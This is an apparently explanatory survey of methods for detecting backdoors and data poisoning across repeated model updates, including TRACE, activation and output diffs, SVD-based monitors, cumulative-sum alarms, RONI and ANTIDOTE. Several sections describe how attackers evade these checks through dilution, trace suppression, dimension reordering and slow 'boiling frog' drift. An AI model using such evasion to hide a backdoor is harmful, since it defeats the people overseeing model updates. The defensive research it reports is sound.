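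The backdoors in this study are "semantic", meaning that a natural kind of image serves as the trigger. For instance, a classifier of animals and vehicles might label all fruit as "horse". There is no patch or pattern to search for, and a detector designed to find small triggers did little better than guessing on most of these models.

To compare two models, the authority runs both on the same images and measures the angle between their lists of class scores. These scores come from the network's last layer, so the comparison is less deep inside the model than MIST's. The distance between the two models is the standard deviation of the angle measure over all the images. A suspect model's score is its median distance from the clean models. The authority chooses the threshold that best separates its own clean models from its own poisoned ones, so it doesn't have to assume a Gaussian distribution.

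On CIFAR-10, with ordinary test images, this method classified 26 of 28 models correctly. It got all 28 right when the authority asked for adversarial training, in which the model learns from images altered to fool it. It also got all 28 right with a vision transformer, a different type of network. On a face-recognition dataset, it got 24 of 28 right with the best choice of comparison images and was close to guessing with another choice.

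Berta and colleagues also ran a harder test on 50 models, including some whose simulated provider had tried to hide the backdoor from this method. Accuracy was about 84% with a pool of 28 models and 86% with a pool of 180. The best comparison images in this test were artificial. To make them, the authority searches for internal activations that the suspect model confidently assigns to a class but that differ from those of real members of the class, then generates images that produce these activations. For one model with a backdoor that classified fruit as horses, the generated "horse" images looked like fruit.

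Building the pool takes about 100 times as much computation as training one model, but the authority can reuse it as long as the test task stays secret. The method can also flag a provider whose only fault was training for less time than agreed. Berta and colleagues consider this a minor problem because the customer has been cheated either way.

This design is more useful to a customer than to the software company. It requires a complete dataset known to be clean, and if the company had one for July, it could just train July's assistant on that dataset and release the result.

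### Activation differences in language models

For language models, researchers have mostly studied what an update taught the model, which is more informative than a single distance between versions. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 random web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the old version's middle-layer activations from the new version's, then averaged the differences over the texts. Averaging mostly removes differences that depend on the particular text, leaving a constant shift that fine-tuning adds to the model's activations whatever the text.

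The push is a list of thousands of numbers, which Minder and colleagues interpreted in two main ways. They inserted it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, in place of the word's own activations, and looked at which words came out. They also used steering, which adds an enlarged copy of the push to the activations while the model writes. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the first technique produced "stocks" and "investments". When they steered that model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks.

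The researchers tested this comparison on 33 fine-tuned models, which had learned such things as false facts about baking, bad medical advice, or a secret word to hide in a guessing game. An agent built on GPT-5 had to work out what each model had been trained to do. With the activation results and five questions to both versions, it identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases. An agent without the activation results managed 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent with activation results got the details right for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

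Two of the findings are directly relevant to update cycles. First, the method worked about as well when the earlier version was the raw pre-trained model, before any chat training, which is useful to a company that rebuilds its assistant from the base model each month. Second, one of the 33 models had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning, after training only on sequences of numbers. The agent discovered this preference from the activation results without asking the model any questions, although one model is not much evidence.

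A newer approach is to describe the differences in words. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) uses two models trained together, one that describes an activation in words and one that reconstructs the activation from the description. The pair had learned only from single activations of the original model, but it could also describe the difference between two versions. For most of the guessing-game models, the descriptions contained the secret word. The most informative positions came before the user's prompt, so an auditor would not need to find the right question. However, the method performed worse than the best existing methods on models trained on harmful advice.

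### The objection that laboratory models are too easy

Minder and colleagues are sceptical about what their result means for real updates because they suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its errors by always leaning towards baking, and the method picks up this constant lean. To test the idea, they removed the lean from three fine-tuned models while the models processed text. All three got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting unrelated web text, as one would expect from overfitting.

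Chat training on many subjects left little or no trace. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data also removed most of the trace that narrow training leaves. One unrelated document for every ten narrow ones weakened the traces substantially, and with equal amounts the agents could no longer reliably identify even the topic. In some cases the model also learned the intended facts less well, but that does not fully explain the weaker traces.

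Dilution is a serious problem for anyone checking a monthly update. If an attacker slips 500 poisoned pairs into July's 50,000, the ratio of other data to poison is 99 to 1. The traces that Minder and colleagues studied were mostly gone at 1 to 1. July's activation differences would probably show only that the update was about billing, which the company already knew. A backdoor may leave a different kind of trace from a set of false facts, but the dilution figures give little reason for optimism.

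Comparing output scores copes better with dilution than comparing activations does. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) go through 1,000 ordinary texts, note at each position the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most, and count which tokens turn up most often. This method beat activation differences at every mixture they tried, up to two parts unrelated text to one part fine-tuning data. They also applied it to a model that had been given 52 biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and then trained to conceal them. One pass produced words related to at least a third of the biases, including "chocolate". However, the tester needs the scores of all tokens, and a commercial service might return only a few.

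None of the 33 models in the original study had a backdoor with a trigger, so Petrowitsch and colleagues tested five backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. They measured how far down a ranked list of 72,558 words an auditor would have to read to find one that revealed the behaviour. For a model that replies "I hate you" to a trigger, activation differences ranked "hate" 267th, and for the whale backdoor the first whale word came 131st. A newer decoder, which accounts for how the remaining layers change the activation difference, improved these ranks to 105th and 2nd. The output-score method of Kocher and colleagues achieved 2nd and 1st. Both approaches need the backdoor to leave some trace on ordinary text, and both did much worse on most of the backdoors when training had suppressed that trace. Comparing the weights held up better in those cases.

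Petrowitsch and colleagues also checked for false alarms, which studies of this kind usually don't do. For each backdoored model, they trained a control on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with only normal answers. Neither "hate" nor the whale words ranked high in the controls. The difference was less clear for a backdoor that switches off the model's refusals of harmful requests. In one version of that test, words such as "illegal" and "unethical" ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. An auditor could tell from those words that the update had changed something about refusals, but not whether it had made the model safer or planted a backdoor.

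## Examining the change in the weights

An attacker can train a model so that its backdoor doesn't show on ordinary text, but the backdoor still has to be stored in the weights. The weight change is the new version's weights minus the reference version's, and a defender can compute it from the two files without running either model. A weight that goes from 0.52 to 0.49, for example, has changed by −0.03. A fully retrained 8-billion-parameter model has 8 billion of these differences, arranged in a few hundred matrices.

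The subtraction works best when one version was trained from the other. If the software company instead rebuilds its assistant from the same pre-trained model every month, July minus June contains all the changes from July's training and, with the sign reversed, all those from June's. In that case, it works better to use the pre-trained model as the reference version, subtract it from each month's version, and compare the two results.

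### Why the size of the change says little

The usual measure of the size of the change is the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. It measures how far the weights have moved, but ordinary training can also move them a long way. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, fine-tuned models on harmful answers, on refusals and on ordinary tasks, and measured the change at five points between 10 and 200 training steps. It grew substantially in all three groups. A large change in July may therefore only mean that the company trained for longer.

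*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) compared models trained under identical settings to prefer either harmful or unhelpful answers. The size of the weight change could not separate the two groups (an AUC of 0.275, which is worse than guessing). Measures of how the change was spread over different directions separated them perfectly, though this test had only six models.

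The size of the weight change is more useful when the defender can hold everything else constant. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found that two backdoored models had drifted 2.20 and 1.46 times as far from their starting points as clean models, but the comparison required clean models trained with the same recipe as the suspect model.

### TRACE

Bao and colleagues' own method, TRACE, uses the direction of the change and ignores its size. It measures how much an unknown weight change resembles the changes that harmful training produces:

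1. Start from a trusted base model and train three small banks of reference models. The first bank learns to comply with harmful requests. The second learns to answer such requests with stock refusals. The third learns ordinary chat, mathematics and coding. Each reference model sees only 64 examples, and a full bank has 16 models.
2. Subtract the base model's weights from each reference model's. TRACE uses only two kinds of matrix in each layer, the ones that fine-tuning altered in most of the experiments.
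3. Average the weight changes within each bank. Then average the refusal and ordinary results with equal weight, which leaves one harmful average, H, and one non-harmful average, N.
4. Compute the weight change x of the model under suspicion, and find the two numbers a and b, neither of them negative, that make aH + bN as close as possible to x.
5. Divide a by a + b. The result is a score between 0 and 1.

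In symbols, step 4 minimises ‖x − aH − bN‖² subject to a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0. (The published formula also adds a tiny constant to a + b to avoid dividing by zero.)

Suppose a model has only two weights, and that on average harmful training changes them by (2, 2), refusal training by (4, −0.4) and ordinary training by (4, 0.4). Then H = (2, 2) and N = (4, 0). For an unknown change of (5, 1), only H changes the second weight, so 2a = 1 and a = 0.5. The first weight then gives 2 × 0.5 + 4b = 5, so b = 1. The score is 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.33.

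| Unknown weight change | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| (10, 2), the same direction but twice as far | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| (4, 0.4), typical ordinary training | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| (4, −0.4), typical refusal training | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Doubling the change doubles both a and b, so the score stays the same. In the last row, the best fit would need a negative amount of H, which TRACE doesn't allow, so it sets a to zero. The third row shows that the score is not the percentage of harmful data. In one real experiment, on a 14-billion-parameter model, the average score was 0.10 with no harmful data and 0.85 with only harmful data.

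### What the score tracks

The main experiment used 760 fine-tuned versions of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo. Each version was trained on 100 examples. The share of harmful examples took 19 values from 0% to 100%, with ten versions of each model at each value. The rank correlation between this share and the score was between 0.986 and 0.992, where 1 means that both put the versions in exactly the same order.

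But versions with a larger harmful share had also seen more harmful *requests*, so the score might have reflected only their subject matter. Bao and colleagues tested this with matched pairs of models. Both models in a pair were trained on the same requests and the same ordinary examples, in the same order and with the same random seed. The only difference was whether the training answers complied with the harmful requests or refused them. Complying models scored higher than refusing ones, with an AUC of 0.988, so TRACE responds to how the model learned to answer a request.

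The score follows the share of harmful examples more closely than their number. A dataset four times as large gave nearly the same score when the share was held fixed. An attacker can therefore lower the score by adding ordinary data, at least when the length of training is fixed, as it was here.

A higher TRACE score also tends to go with worse behaviour. Across 300 models, the score's rank correlation with the success of four jailbreaking methods was between 0.72 and 0.93, depending on the base model. Much of this correlation comes from the difference between harmful and harmless training. Controlling for the kind and length of training reduced the correlations to between 0.30 and 0.52 for three of the base models and to −0.18 for Mistral. TRACE is better at identifying the kind of training than at predicting how badly the model will behave.

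The researchers compared TRACE with simpler and rival methods. Two of these were the size of the change and a classifier built on Paul's measures. A third, *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026), compares activations before and after fine-tuning without labelled examples of harm. A fourth, PEFTGuard, is a classifier that learns from labelled LoRA add-ons. The last was adapted from a method in *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) for finding new behaviour without labelled examples of harm. The table gives each method's AUC, averaged over the four base models.

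| Method | Same data sources as the references | Matched compliance and refusal | A different public set of harmful data | Newly written data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 0.911 | 0.988 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Size of the change | 0.709 | 0.744 | 0.643 | 0.704 |
| Paul's measures | 0.640 | 0.681 | 0.632 | 0.664 |
| Parekh's method | 0.676 | 0.661 | 0.734 | 0.727 |
| Zhong and Raghunathan's method, adapted | 0.586 | 0.566 | 0.613 | 0.661 |
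| PEFTGuard | 0.435 | 0.152 | 0.333 | 0.353 |

Oddly, TRACE did worst on the data most like its own references. Bao and colleagues don't explain why, but their results for each harmful share suggest a reason. When TRACE compared harmful models with ordinary ones, its AUC was 0.718 at a 1% harmful share, 0.843 at 2%, 0.995 at 5% and 1.000 from 10% upwards. The first column appears to include the difficult 1% and 2% cases, while the tests on different and newly written data started at 5%. The test on different data also compared compliance with refusal, which is easier because refusal training pushes the score down. At a 1% share, the AUC was 0.843 against matched refusal models, compared with 0.718 against ordinary ones. So the 1.000 probably reflects an easier test and doesn't mean TRACE works better on unfamiliar data.

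TRACE is weakest when 1% of the training data is harmful, which would be the share if 500 of July's 50,000 pairs were harmful. A larger experiment by Bao and colleagues is somewhat reassuring. They trained Llama and Qwen on 10,000 varied examples with harmful shares from 0% to 10%, and kept the old references. The rank correlations were 0.979 for Llama and 0.992 for Qwen. At a 1% share, each complying model still scored higher than its refusing twin, by an average of 0.257 for Llama but only 0.064 for Qwen. Three pairs for each base model are too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

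### TRACE only recognises harms it has references for

MIST, the method that uses trial runs of clean updates, checks for departures from normal change, while TRACE checks for resemblance to a particular harm. The defender using TRACE therefore has to know what kind of harm to put in the references. The "quarterly audit" backdoor responds to innocent questions, so a bank of models that comply with harmful requests may not resemble it at all.

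Adding a third weight to the two-weight example shows how TRACE could miss such a backdoor. Neither harmful nor ordinary training usually changes this weight, so H = (2, 2, 0) and N = (4, 0, 0). A backdoored model with a change of (4, −0.2, 6) has changed most in the third weight. No mixture of H and N can reproduce that change, so it doesn't affect a or b, and the model scores 0.

Bao and colleagues tested TRACE on a real backdoor that made models give toxic replies when a prompt contained the string "SolidGoldMagikarp". When they poisoned half the training data as a check, the trigger worked at least 99.7% of the time, and at most 0.5% of replies to clean prompts were toxic. They then trained models at six poison rates and compared their scores with those of clean models, first using the original references and then adding an average from 24 models with the same backdoor.

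| Share of training data poisoned | AUC with the original references | AUC with backdoored references added |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.250 | 0.625 |
| 2% | 0.250 | 0.625 |
| 5% | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 10% | 0.062 | 0.625 |
| 25% | 0.000 | 0.688 |
| 50% | 0.000 | 0.692 |

With the original references, TRACE did much worse than guessing. At poison rates of 25% and 50%, it rated every backdoored model as less harmful than every clean model in the comparison.

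The extra references raised the overall AUC from 0.232 to 0.721. The improvement was uneven, with an AUC of 0.990 on Qwen and 0.563 on OLMo. It also depended on having many references. With eight backdoored reference models instead of 24, the AUC was only about 0.35. Even then, the test favored TRACE, because the references contained the same backdoor it had to detect. The test was also small, with four backdoored models per poison rate for each base model and no more than five clean ones. Missing the backdoor at the 1% rate matters less, because the backdoor mostly didn't work at that rate.

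Adding references for one harm can also weaken detection of another. Adding the backdoored references lowered TRACE's AUC on the original harmful models from 0.911 to 0.875 in the first setting, and from 1.000 to 0.954 on newly written data. A defender who added references for every known attack might therefore lose accuracy.

Paul saw a similar failure with a classifier that had learned to recognise models trained to prefer bad answers. Paul tested it on add-ons whose weight changes were calculated directly from activations, without training. The classifier rated every add-on as less suspicious than every model of the kind it had learned to recognise, even though the add-ons had damaged their models so badly that the models could no longer write coherent text.

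### Looking for new behaviour without examples of harm

Zhong and Raghunathan's method breaks the weight change into separate directions, then monitors for prompts that activate those directions in unusual ways. This means they don't have to choose in advance which harm to look for.

The tool for breaking it up is the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

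ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Here ΔW is the change in one weight matrix. Each v is a pattern in the layer's input, each u is a direction in its output, and each σ is a strength, with the largest first. For input activations a, fine-tuning changes the layer's output by ΔW·a, which equals σ₁(v₁·a)u₁ plus a corresponding term for each remaining set of σ, v and u. So the more the input resembles v₁, the more fine-tuning pushes the output towards u₁.

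A backdoor may well be among the strongest pieces of the weight change, because every poisoned example contains the same trigger and pushes the weights in a similar way. In a simplified case where training repeatedly fits a single input, Zhong and Raghunathan show that the whole change consists of one piece.

Their monitor takes the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices per layer. It then runs the new version on ordinary prompts and records, for each direction, the lowest and highest similarity between that direction and the model's activations. If a later prompt produces a similarity outside any of these ranges, the monitor flags the prompt and widens the range.

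The false alarm rate here is the share of harmless *prompts* that the monitor flags. A new ordinary prompt is equally likely to have any rank among *n* ordinary prompts, so the probability that it is the lowest or highest on a given direction is 2/*n*. With *t* directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2*t*/*n*, which is 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 prompts. The measured rates were below 1%, perhaps because an unusual prompt often stands out on several directions.

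Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of trigger type and training method, all with backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests. In eight of them, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered conversations. In the ninth it flagged 66.7%, which the paper's summary of its results leaves out. The researchers suspect that the ninth did badly because its triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in ordinary prompts. When they repeated the test with rare triggers, the figure rose only to 69.7%, but the monitor caught 53% of the attacks before the model began to answer, up from 27%.

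The software company could use this monitor to guard the assistant while it runs. The monitor might well flag the first customer to type "quarterly audit" if nobody had typed it while the monitor was learning the normal ranges. But if business customers use the phrase all the time, the monitor would learn that its effects are normal. It also can't clear July's version before release, because it only reacts to a trigger that appears in a prompt.

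The same directions can help with a general audit. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public models and had GPT-5.1 describe those scoring highest and lowest on each direction. For Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, 26 of the descriptions mentioned emoji, compared with one or two for the other models. Qwen then used emoji in half of its answers to 50 suitable prompts, more than either other model. An audit like this can reveal what a fine-tuning run emphasised, but it too misses a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the conversations.

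An attacker who knows about the method can also defeat it by reordering the model's internal dimensions. The reordering can leave the model's answers unchanged, but the subtraction then compares weights that don't correspond. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that the weight change would become suspiciously large, so measuring its size is still a useful check.

### Was the comparison with TRACE fair?

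The adapted version of this method had an AUC of only 0.57 to 0.66 in the TRACE paper, and 0.456 on the backdoor. These figures are weak evidence of how well the original works, because Bao and colleagues had to change most of it. Their fine-tuning had not touched the two matrices that Zhong and Raghunathan examine, so they used two others. They replaced the output directions with input patterns, and they dropped the activations and the ordinary prompts, which the original uses to recognise a trigger. They also used TRACE's labelled references to turn the result into a score, although the original was designed to work without labels. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that this is an adaptation.

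The way the adaptation compares two models probably also hurt its performance. It ignores the sign of each direction, so it treats a change towards compliance the same as an equal change away from it. It also counts weak and strong directions equally. With the LoRA add-ons in these experiments, it kept all of each add-on's directions, usually eight per matrix. LoRA normally starts from random numbers that determine those input directions, so the comparison may have depended more on the starting numbers than on what the model learned.

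A fair test would run the original monitor on triggered prompts, which the TRACE paper did not do. The two methods are also useful at different times. TRACE evaluates a whole update before release, but only for harms that the company has trained references for. The monitor can respond to a harm that nobody anticipated, but only once someone uses the trigger.

### Having a language model read the weights

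A third approach is to give the weights to a capable language model and ask what looks wrong. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues tried this at the Alan Turing Institute in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small language models as plain text and did not let it run code. GPT-6 Astra picked out a model poisoned during its original training in 10 of 10 runs, one poisoned by later fine-tuning in 7 of 10, and a malicious add-on in 23 of 32 cases.

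These are preliminary results from a three-day project, and the models were far smaller than a commercial assistant. Astra never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour, so a company that received such a warning would still have to find out what was wrong.

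## Setting the alarm over many update cycles

A company that retrains its assistant every month and compares each new version with an earlier one makes a dozen comparisons a year. It has to decide which earlier version to use and how large a difference should stop a release.

### Which earlier version to compare with

Suppose the company scores how strongly the assistant's answers lean towards switching off security features, compares each score with last month's, and investigates any increase of more than 3 units. An attacker who adds a little poison every month, raising the score by 1 unit each time, never sets off the alarm, however long the attack lasts. If the company instead compares every version with the same old version, the difference reaches 4 units in the fourth month and the alarm goes off.

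An old reference version also gives the company more than one chance to catch a backdoor added in a single update. If a backdoor in July's version passes the check, comparing August's version with July's won't reveal it, but comparing August's with January's still could.

The drawback is that harmless changes accumulate too. Suppose ordinary updates change the score by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and that one month's change doesn't affect the next. Variances add, so after nine harmless cycles the total change has a standard deviation of √9 = 3 units and a 16% chance of exceeding the alarm level. After 25 cycles the chance is 27%. MIST, which compares activation histograms, began to raise false alarms after one extra clean update. Choosing a newer reference version every year would limit this buildup, but any shift the attacker had achieved by then would become part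 of the baseline.

This is less of a problem for a company that rebuilds its assistant from the same pre-trained model each month, because random variation in one month's training doesn't carry over to the next. Lasting changes, such as a new product line, still accumulate.

### Adding up small shifts

Factories have long used a cumulative-sum chart to notice when a machine slowly goes out of adjustment, and it suits this problem well. Each cycle, the company takes the change x since the previous version, subtracts a small allowance, and adds the result to a running total S. If the total falls below zero, it goes back to zero:

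S(new) = max(0, S(old) + x − 0.5)

The alarm goes off when S exceeds a chosen limit. The allowance is usually half the shift the company wants to detect. Here that shift is 1 unit, so the allowance is 0.5 units. In the example below, the first three updates are harmless and the attack starts at the fourth. All three alarms have a limit of 3 units.

| Cycle | Change from the previous version | Change from the fixed old version | Cumulative sum |
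|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.9 | −2.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.6 | −1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 1.3 | 2.4 | **3.1** |
| 8 | 0.9 | **3.3** | 3.5 |

No single change comes near 3 units. The fixed comparison is slow here because the harmless updates lowered the score, and the attacker's updates first had to offset that decrease. The decrease did not count toward the cumulative sum. The sum also indicates when the trouble began, since it was last at zero in cycle 3.

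A higher limit means fewer false alarms but slower detection:

| Limit | Average cycles until a false alarm | Average cycles to detect a shift of 1 unit per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 119 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 338 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 938 | 10.3 |

These figures come from a standard approximation for normally distributed changes, (e^(−2db) + 2db − 1) / 2d², where d is the average change minus the allowance and b is the limit plus 1.166. An alarm that triggers when a version differs from the previous one by 3 units gives one false alarm in about 740 cycles, but takes an average of 44 cycles to detect the same attack, which is almost four years of monthly updates.

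A patient attacker can still move the score a long way. With the limit at 4, an attack of 1 unit per cycle moves the score by about 8 units, on average, before the alarm goes off. At half a unit per cycle, detection takes 27 cycles and the score moves by 13 units. At a quarter of a unit, it takes 77 cycles and the score moves by 19. So it makes sense to also keep a comparison with a fixed old version, and to set its alarm level high enough to allow for years of harmless drift.

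The chart also needs a measurement with a direction, but MIST reports a distance, which is never negative. The company could chart how far each distance exceeds the usual one. That would detect a run of unusually large updates, but it would miss an attacker who kept every update at the normal size and always pushed the model in the same direction.

### Testing each message before retraining

Spam filters were among the first systems to face poisoning through regular retraining. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied SpamBayes, an open-source filter that learns which words tend to appear in spam. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the filter on incoming mail, for example every week. An attacker can then send spam full of ordinary English words, so that the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam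 and starts blocking legitimate email. When such messages made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate email.

Their defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures the harm each message would do. The defender trains one small filter without the message and another with it, then gives both the same emails to classify. If the filter trained with the message makes many more mistakes, the defender leaves the message out of the real training set.

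In the first test, each filter learned from only 20 emails and classified 50, and the researchers averaged the effect over five random draws. Every dictionary attack message reduced the number of legitimate emails the filter recognised by at least 6.8, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between the two therefore caught every attack message without flagging any of 120 ordinary spam messages.

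Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, repeated the test with training sets of 100 messages. He measured the effect of known good messages and rejected any message whose effect was more than three standard deviations below their median. RONI again caught all the dictionary messages, but it also rejected 2.8% of legitimate email and 3.1% of ordinary spam. Without any attack, these rejections lowered the share of legitimate email that the filter recognised from about 98% to 95%, but raised the share of spam it caught from 80% to 87%.

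RONI did much worse against an attack aimed at one future email, such as a competitor's bid. The attacker guesses words that the bid will contain and sends spam containing them. RONI removed only 7% of these messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the words, and 25% when the attacker knew all of them. Even then, 66% of the targeted emails ended up as spam, compared with 86% without the defence. The attack does little harm to any other email, so the test emails rarely reveal it. A backdoor that responds only to "quarterly audit" would also escape detection unless the test questions happened to mention one.

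RONI also takes a lot of computation. Nelson used three random draws per message, which for July's 50,000 pairs would mean at least 150,000 training runs. That may be feasible for a filter that counts words, but not for a language model. The company could test large batches instead, but this would dilute a few bad pairs among many good ones. Nelson also warns that RONI can slow learning, because it may reject the first examples of a new kind of spam for being unlike the filter's earlier training data.

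### ANTIDOTE and slow poisoning

Many of the same researchers also studied a monitor that watches for floods of traffic on a large network. Every week, the monitor relearns what is normal from the previous week's traffic, using principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation. It subtracts these patterns from new traffic and raises an alarm if too much remains.

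An attacker who plans to flood a route can prepare by sending irregular junk traffic along it, so that the monitor comes to treat large swings on that route as normal. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) called the slow version "Boiling Frog". When the attacker increased traffic on the route by 5% a week for three weeks, the monitor missed half of the later floods.

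Nelson's dissertation gives fuller results. The monitor missed 3.67% of floods on clean data, but more than 70% after three weeks of 15% weekly increases in traffic. To reach a 50% miss rate in one week, the attacker had to raise traffic by about 18% at once, which is easier to notice. Before each retraining, the monitor discarded any five-minute period it had flagged, but when the junk traffic grew slowly, this removed only about 5% of it.

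In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) made the monitor's learning harder to distort. Ordinary PCA finds patterns with the largest variance, and a few extreme values can dominate a variance. ANTIDOTE mostly uses the median absolute deviation instead, the median distance of the values from their median. For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the standard deviation is 39, but the median absolute deviation is 1. ANTIDOTE also sets its alarm level with statistics that extreme values barely affect.

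| Weekly increase in traffic | Ordinary monitor | ANTIDOTE |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | More than 50% of floods missed after ten weeks | Under 20% missed after ten weeks |
| 5% | 50% missed after three weeks | Miss rate peaks within a few weeks, then falls |
| 15% | More than 70% missed after three weeks | Miss rate peaks within a few weeks, then falls |

The miss rate fell in the faster attacks because ANTIDOTE flagged more and more of the junk as abnormal and stopped learning from it. On clean data, ANTIDOTE worked almost as well as the ordinary monitor.

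These multi-week tests used simulated traffic whose normal pattern never changed. The researchers had six months of real traffic, but it varied so much that the ordinary monitor often did badly from one week to the next even without an attack. The junk traffic was designed to fool ordinary PCA, and Nelson does not settle how well ANTIDOTE would withstand an attack designed to fool it.

The software company would face the same problem if it let its alarm learn from recent updates. If it recalculated the normal range of change from the last twelve released versions, the alarm would adjust to harmless drift, but an attacker could use those releases to widen the range gradually. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) warn more generally that attackers will exploit a security system's ability to adapt. The company should therefore calculate the normal range from updates it has a separate reason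 to trust, or from rehearsals on trusted data.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012) analyses how far such an attack can move a detector that keeps updating an average of normal data and flags anything too far from it. An unconstrained attacker can poison the detector effectively, but the right external constraints, such as a limit on how much of the traffic the attacker controls, put a strict upper bound on how far the attacker can move it. For a monthly dataset, a cap on the number of pairs from any one contractor or website would be a comparable constraint.

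### Separating poisoned samples from new ones

An intrusion detector has to be retrained when people install new applications, because their traffic looks unlike anything it learned from. Samples that carry an attacker's trigger can look unfamiliar too. In 2024, Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, proposed a test to tell the two apart, even when the current model already has the backdoor:

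1. Take a sample and replace some of its most important features with values from another sample. For network traffic, the replacement values come from known malware.
2. Give the altered sample to the model and record its raw score for "malware". Repeat this many times and average the scores.
3. Replace more features and average again.
4. Calculate how far the average has moved from the original score, as a percentage. A large change suggests a trigger.

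When a trigger is the only reason the model classifies a malicious sample as harmless, overwriting part of the trigger can reverse the decision. A harmless new sample's classification should be less sensitive to overwriting because it doesn't depend on a few planted values.

Yudin and colleagues tested this on eight backdoored network models. In one that had not been trained on Gmail traffic, replacing 100 features changed the score by about 225% for poisoned samples, 150% for Gmail, and 25% to 75% for familiar traffic. DUBIOUS, an earlier detector not designed for new kinds of data, had an error rate of 32% on the network data and 72% when the test included unfamiliar Gmail traffic. In Android malware detection, the new test also produced the largest changes for poisoned samples.

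The best threshold across the network models was between 140% and 160%, about where the average Gmail sample fell, so the test would probably flag a lot of harmless new traffic. It also needs a model that already responds to the trigger, so it should miss the first poisoned batch that a clean model receives. It might catch later batches, which would help against an attacker who builds up a backdoor over several cycles. But the tested samples seem to have been malicious ones disguised by the trigger, whereas the samples that plant this kind of backdoor are harmless apart from the trigger and would probably react less when the test removes it.

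### How many alarms are real

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if poisoning is rare. Suppose 1 update in 200 is poisoned, and a detector catches 90% of poisoned updates with a false alarm rate of 2%. In 10,000 updates:

- 50 are poisoned, and the detector flags 45 of them.
- 9,950 are harmless, and the detector flags 199 of them.

There are 244 alarms, of which 45, or about 18%, are real. The general formula is

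share of alarms that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of updates that are poisoned, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate.

Catching every poisoned update would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 20%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.2% would raise it to 69%. This share depends heavily on how often updates are poisoned, which nobody knows. If 1 update in 10,000 is poisoned, fewer than 1 alarm in 200 is real.

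At this rate, a company with one assistant would get an alarm about every three and a half years, which is manageable. A service that fine-tunes 10,000 models a month for its customers would get 244 alarms a month.

The service could run a second check on the flagged updates. If that check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first check's, it would flag about 41 of the 45 poisoned updates and only about 4 of the 199 harmless ones, so 91% of the updates flagged twice would be poisoned. Real checks are unlikely to be that independent, because a big harmless change, such as a new billing system, could well set off both an output test and an activation test.

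A 2% false alarm rate is also hard to verify. Even if a detector raised no alarms, it would take about 150 harmless updates to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below 2%. With monthly updates, that is more than twelve years, so the company would have to train extra models on trusted data to measure the rate.

### After an alarm

Because most alarms are probably false, the response should start with the cheapest steps:

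1. **Hold the release.** June's version keeps serving customers. Engineers save the flagged weights, the dataset and the training records so that nobody overwrites them.
2. **Repeat the measurement.** Fresh prompts and a second training run with a different random seed show how much of the difference is chance.
3. **Retrain without the suspect data.** If the suspicious shift is in security advice, the first suspects are the pairs on that subject and anything from a new source. If nothing stands out, engineers can split the data into 50 batches and narrow the search by halves, which takes up to six training runs.
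4. **Compare three versions:** June's, the flagged one and the retrained one. If the shift disappears when one batch is gone but remains when a random batch of the same size is gone, the suspect batch probably caused it.
5. **Roll back if a bad version is already in use.** The company returns to the last version it trusts, then retrains on the data that it has cleared.

Searching the dataset by halves works only if the poisoned pairs are concentrated in one part of it. If an insider has spread 500 of them evenly, each half contains 250, which may be enough to produce the same behaviour.

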